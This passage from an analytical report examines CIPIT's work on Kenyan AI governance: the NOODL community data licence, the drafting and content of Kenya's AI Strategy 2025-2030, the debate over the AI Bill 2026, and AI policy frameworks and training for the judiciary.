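Okorie and Omino's answer is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which sets different conditions for different users. Okorie led its development in 2024, and CIPIT was one of three research groups that worked on it. The terms for a Dholuo dataset would compare with those of standard licences like this:

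| Licence | A startup in Nairobi | A company in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Zero | May use and sell it freely | May use and sell it freely |
| Creative Commons Attribution | Must credit the creators | Must credit the creators |
| Creative Commons non-commercial, no derivatives | May not sell or adapt it | May not sell or adapt it |
| NOODL | Must share adaptations under the same licence, and may sell products only outside Africa and other developing nations | Must share adaptations under the same licence, and give the community a benefit it asks for |

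The benefit could be money, access to computers or an equal part in the project. The legal reasoning draws on a 2022 copyright case in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that the law sometimes has to treat people differently to avoid discriminating against them. The case concerned blind readers, whose difficulty in getting books is much easier to establish than a dataset user's disadvantage. A multinational's Nairobi office, for instance, might present itself as a local user.

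The limit on sales is the hardest part to defend. As Okorie and Omino describe it, African users "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". This protects speakers from having to pay for their own language. But a startup that made a Dholuo spellchecker could not sell it to Dholuo speakers in Kenya, who would presumably be most of its customers, and would have to rely on grants or find buyers abroad. The rule could therefore cut off income for the local developers the licence is meant to help.

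Advocates of open data reply that standard licences work because they are simple. Anyone can see in advance what they may do with a dataset, without asking permission, and researchers in different countries can use the same terms. Okorie and Omino accept much of this, which is why they put all their conditions in a single document. But a benefit set by each community is less predictable than a fixed rule, and a small foreign university might give up on a dataset that a large company would pay to use.

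Creative Commons, which publishes the most widely used open licences, has conceded part of the criticism. In *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*, written after discussions with Omino, Okorie and others, it accepts that making something open does not make it fair and asks whether it should redefine openness, but does not commit to a new licence.

Maseno University in Kenya applied NOODL to Dholuo language datasets in 2025, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Its success will depend on whether a foreign company accepts the terms and a community receives something in return. Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026), in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, analysed 249 African language projects and found a more basic problem: many lacked licensing documents, which leaves even well-meaning users unsure what the creators allow.

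## Kenya's AI strategy, the AI bill and the training of officials

Kenya's ministry for ICT and the digital economy began work on a national AI strategy in April 2024, and Omino and Ogonjo both took part. The strategy, launched in 2025, is not legally binding. Since then, a senator has tried to regulate AI by statute while the government drafts a separate policy. CIPIT has published an assessment of the senator's bill, and it trains officials and judges who have to deal with AI in the meantime.

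### How the government made the strategy

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) describes how it was drafted. The drafting team first reviewed other countries' strategies and held three workshops with a large group of people involved in AI in Kenya. The group elected a smaller working group, which met six times to discuss themes and comment on the findings.

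The team interviewed officials and development partners, and held focus groups with industry, academics and civil society. It also held town halls with technology communities in the counties and ran an online survey. The survey drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from academia, civil society and business, but the strategy does not give the number of respondents. Some respondents wanted AI to develop before the government imposed rules, while others wanted clear laws from the outset. Focus group participants warned that too much regulation could hold back small firms.

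CIPIT says there was also a call for public comments. The team then presented the strategy at two workshops, one for the public sector and one for people working in AI, and reported that participants largely agreed with it. More than 500 people attended the launch in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. The article quotes Omino as saying the participatory approach had grounded the strategy in "a holistic Kenyan perspective". She had worked on the strategy, so this is not an outside assessment. The town halls were also aimed at people in technology, who probably see AI differently from a farmer or a clerk whose job it may change.

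### What the strategy promises

The government wants Kenya to become a regional leader in AI research, innovation and commercialisation. The strategy's three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Its four enablers are governance, talent development, investment, and a culture of ethics, equity and inclusion. Some of the targets are very ambitious, such as building three AI data centres and a national semiconductor factory within five years. The tables listing these projects have columns for outcomes and indicators but not for costs.

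The main governance commitments are to:

- write a national policy on AI and other emerging technologies
- set local ethics and safety standards, and use audits to check that systems meet them
- create a national AI risk and safety institute
- revise existing laws, including those on employment, intellectual property and computer crime
- begin with soft regulation and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision
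- develop an AI Act "as AI matures in Kenya"
- require ethical impact assessments for AI in the public sector and give citizens a way to complain

The strategy does not define maturity, so people can use the same sentence to argue for a law now or in ten years. Its indicators are also weak. The one for safety is the number of standards, policies and regulations that Kenya adopts, which the government could raise without testing any AI systems. The strategy also does not specify what the safety institute would test. The institute could test imported models before hospitals or ministries use them, a subject that CIPIT's surveys left out.

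### CIPIT's part in it

The strategy's annex names seven technical experts, including Omino as legal expert. Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, was the lead consultant. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, implemented the project and supplied three of the seven experts.

Ogonjo was one of 24 people in the working group. The others included four from GIZ, Germany's development agency, and people from companies such as Safaricom and Microsoft, the ministries of ICT and defence, law firms and research groups. None of the steering committee's eight members came from CIPIT; seven were from the ICT ministry and one was from GIZ.

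The European Union and Germany's development ministry paid for the strategy, and a GIZ team gave technical advice throughout. In the acknowledgments, the government also thanks the British foreign ministry and IDRC, which funds CIPIT. CIPIT therefore contributed legal expertise as one member of a large working group, but it did not lead the project. The strategy doesn't attribute passages to individual experts, so it doesn't show how much of the text Omino wrote. Her Creative Commons biography mentions an advisory board seat, which may refer to this work, although the strategy's annex lists no advisory board.

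### Whether the strategy uses CIPIT's framework

Ogonjo's article for CIPIT presents the centre's stakeholder framework as part of the strategy, which is partly true. The strategy's drafters wrote that they had applied "an African lens" and sorted stakeholders by their claims to fair economic opportunity, political equality and authenticity, the same three kinds of claim as in the paper by Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg. The wording is too close to be a coincidence, but the stakeholder analysis credits neither the paper nor CIPIT.

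The drafters then changed methods and rated eight groups by interest and influence. They defined interest as a group's right to expect the strategy to address its needs, and influence as its ability to reward or punish the strategy.

| Group | Examples | Interest | Influence | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Startup associations, consultancies | High | High | Involve them |
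| Researchers | Universities, including Strathmore | High | High | Involve them |
| Investors | Foreign donors, venture capital firms | High | High | Involve them |
| Customers | Citizens, ministries, business associations | High | Low | Involve them periodically |
| Infrastructure providers | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | High | Low | Involve them periodically |
| Communities | Law Society, National Assembly, African Union | Low | High | Keep them informed |
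| Regulators | Data Commissioner, Central Bank | Low | High | Keep them informed |
| Media and advertising | Media Council, Editors Guild | Low | Low | Inform them periodically |

CIPIT's six roles and three tiers don't appear in these results. The maize grower with the crop-advice app, who had three roles in the centre's framework, is only a customer here. The government must involve the donors who paid for the strategy, but it needs to involve customers only periodically. The "communities" are mostly institutions. Some ratings also look doubtful. The drafters rated Google, Microsoft and Nvidia low on influence over the strategy, although people interviewed for it complained that big technology companies had disproportionate influence in Kenya's AI sector.

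The centre's ideas thus informed the strategy's reasoning but had little visible effect on its ratings. The matrix measures power, which CIPIT's framework leaves out. However, its power ratings determine who is consulted, which favours groups that are already powerful.

### Criticism of the strategy

In *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, Muchiri (2025) praised the public participation but argued that the strategy treats local communities only as sources of data, validators of systems and passive consumers. She pointed out that a health service built on AI can't work without local languages, so the people who speak them are producers as well as users. She also criticised the strategy for recognising intellectual property but not the customary laws by which communities govern shared knowledge.

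The stakeholder table supports her first point, although the government lists co-creation among the strategy's principles and promises to include indigenous knowledge. Her second point is awkward for CIPIT, which was helping to develop the NOODL licence for community datasets in the year the government drafted the strategy. Neither the ministry nor CIPIT appears to have replied to her.

Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in technology policy thought the strategy premature and too close to the European Union's risk-based approach, but it does not name them. Their concern about the EU's approach is understandable given the European funding, but the EU regulates AI through a binding law, and the strategy leaves such a law for later.

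### The AI Bill 2026

That postponement lasted less than a year. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) records that the Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. The bill is meant to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act, according to Nyarangi's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (2026). Pressure also came from the courts. iAfrica reports that on 6 February the High Court issued an order on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality.

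The bill would create an AI Commissioner with the power to audit systems, demand records and impose fines. It would sort AI systems by how much they threaten health, safety, rights, the environment and society, and ban those with unacceptable risks. A hospital that wanted to use a high-risk diagnostic tool, for instance, would first have to assess the tool's risks and effects on human rights. Employers would have to soften job losses through measures such as retraining. CIPIT explains that serious offences, such as skipping a required assessment or misusing synthetic media, could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison or both. Lesser offences, such as breaching transparency rules, could bring a fine of up to one million shillings, six months in prison or both.

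### CIPIT's view of the bill

In the same commentary, CIPIT describes Kenya's soft-law approach as arguably appropriate while AI is still changing and the country has to balance innovation with regulation. Its main objection to the bill is that it appeared before the government had finished the national AI policy it began in November 2025. Parliament would therefore be writing binding rules before the country had decided what they were for. CIPIT also asks whether Kenya's AI sector is mature enough for a statute, and whether an existing body such as the Data Commissioner's office could do the new commissioner's job.

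In its commentary, CIPIT welcomes the bill's attention to institutions, human rights, workers and public understanding of AI, and notes that Kenya scored only 8.79 out of 100 in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI. But it finds that the bill gives no clear criteria for assigning systems to risk classes and doesn't link the classes to the ways Kenyans already use AI. Without clear criteria, a lender can't tell whether its credit-scoring app is high-risk, and so whether skipping an assessment would be a crime. CIPIT also finds that the definition of a sandbox has too little detail to show what one would be for.

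CIPIT also argues, less convincingly, that the penalties focus too narrowly on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and therefore on generative AI. By its own summary, most of the offences have nothing to do with synthetic media. Those offences include deploying a banned system, failing to assess a high-risk one and misusing AI in the public sector.

The commentary concludes that the bill is underdeveloped and should be one step in a longer process, aligned with the policy. It does not propose new wording or directly call on the Senate to reject the bill. Two of CIPIT's staff worked on the strategy that put soft regulation before an Act, so CIPIT is not neutral about that order.

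### The case for passing it

Onyango (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, Strathmore University's Policy Brief No. 9. Onyango compared the bill with international standards and urged parliament to pass it with seven amendments. The university lists Onyango at its Business School and a centre for social behaviour change, so the brief is not CIPIT's work.

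Onyango agrees with CIPIT that the bill lacks clear standards for measuring risk, but would require the commissioner to publish them within a year of the law taking effect. He also wants accredited outside auditors, power over foreign systems that affect people in Kenya, and a requirement that AI perform fairly across Kenya's languages. He rejects a full redraft, which he estimates would take 18 to 24 months, because companies and public bodies would keep deploying AI without binding rules. He somewhat overstates the gap, since the Data Protection Act already covers automated decisions and personal data. But CIPIT's preferred order would leave the wait for an Act open-ended, because the strategy sets no date for one.

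He considers the fines far too low. Five million shillings is about $38,000, which the largest AI companies earn in less than an hour. By contrast, Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that the Senate's ICT committee found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy, and feared that they would drive local developers out of the market.

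Both can be right, because a fixed maximum fine could cost a startup with yearly revenue of ten million shillings half of that revenue but would hardly affect a multinational. Onyango's proposal would deal with both problems by setting fines at 2% or more of revenue, with a separate cap for small businesses and public bodies. Ngugi writes that the bill already allowed fines based on turnover, but neither CIPIT nor Onyango describes such a provision.

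### The draft policy

While the Senate considered the bill, the government was drafting its Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. CIPIT mentions this process in its commentary but does not claim to have taken part in it.

The draft proposes an AI Council and promises an Act to establish it. According to Kambua, in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, the draft does not acknowledge that a similar bill is already before the Senate. CIPESA, a group that works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, pointed this out in a submission in August 2026. If both plans went ahead, the hospital with the diagnostic tool might have to deal with an AI Commissioner, an AI Council and the Data Commissioner.

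CIPESA and CIPIT both want the policy and the bill to fit together, but they differ in emphasis. CIPIT is mainly worried about legislating too early, whereas CIPESA is worried about weak safeguards and wants Kenya to make its human rights principles legally binding. It asked for:

- mandatory assessments of how high-risk systems affect human rights and women
- a more independent council that can audit, enforce and report directly to parliament
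- clear liability, so that people whom AI harms can get redress
- protection for data workers, such as those who label data and moderate content
- a seat for civil society on the policy's steering committee

CIPESA also warned that many Kenyan institutions lack the staff and money to enforce new rules. Rotich and Kitili found the same weakness in the enforcement of data protection law. Any of these plans would face this problem, because a new commissioner or council would need specialists whom existing regulators already struggle to hire.

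### Where both texts stood in late 2026

The bill went to the committee in April 2026, when the Senate also invited public comments (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*). The committee's rejection became public in October. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill, arguing that legislation should wait for a national policy.

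A committee can't stop a bill by itself, so the Senate could still take this one up, but that now looks unlikely. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page from Mzalendo, a Kenyan group that tracks parliament, listed the bill in August as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. The policy was a draft in August, and the committee's advice to wait for it suggests it was still unfinished in December.

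The committee made the same argument about sequence that CIPIT had made earlier. It may not have taken the argument from CIPIT, because the strategy had already set out the same order. Kenya currently has no dedicated AI law.

### The East African AI Policy Hub

CIPIT started its East African AI Policy Hub in June 2025 to help officials in Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania with AI policy. The hub conducts research, brings policymakers together and trains them, with particular attention to gender and disability. CIPIT hopes the four countries will develop a more consistent approach to AI.

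Its main course is a fellowship for policymakers, regulators and officials who work with technology or data or run public AI projects. Two cohorts have completed it. In its account, CIPIT does not say how many people took part or which countries they came from. It also describes no project with a public institution in Uganda, Rwanda or Tanzania comparable to the one with Kenya's courts, so the hub's regional reach is hard to judge.

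### AI in Kenya's courts

CIPIT has been working with the Kenyan Judiciary on an AI Adoption Policy Framework, which would set out where courts may and must not use AI. AI could help with legal research, transcription, case management and office work. The framework would limit its use in judicial reasoning and decisions, and wherever it might affect fundamental rights. A judge could use software to transcribe a hearing or find earlier cases, but would have to weigh the evidence and reach the verdict personally.

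The reasons are constitutional as well as technical. People in court are entitled to a fair procedure and an independent judge, and someone must be accountable for the result. If software suggested a sentence and the judge simply signed it, an appeal court would have no human reasoning to review.

The boundary will be harder to apply in practice. Even when used for legal research, a chatbot may invent cases. A tool that summarises a long file can affect the decision by leaving out an important fact. Case management can raise questions of fairness if software decides whose bail application a judge hears first. A rule that permits a whole category of tasks would not address these problems, so judges would also need to know how to check what the software produces.

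CIPIT runs a series of Judicial AI Masterclasses and a Judicial AI Fellowship. They cover how AI systems work, their benefits and risks, and how courts should govern them.

The Judiciary does not appear to have adopted the framework. CIPIT writes about developing it but does not mention its adoption or any court that follows it. The centre has also published no measured results from the judicial training or the policy fellowship. It writes that the fellowship "successfully equipped" its two cohorts, but the only figure it gives is the number of cohorts. One way to measure the training would be to give judges AI-written case summaries containing invented citations and see whether those who had attended a masterclass caught more of the invented citations than those who had not.
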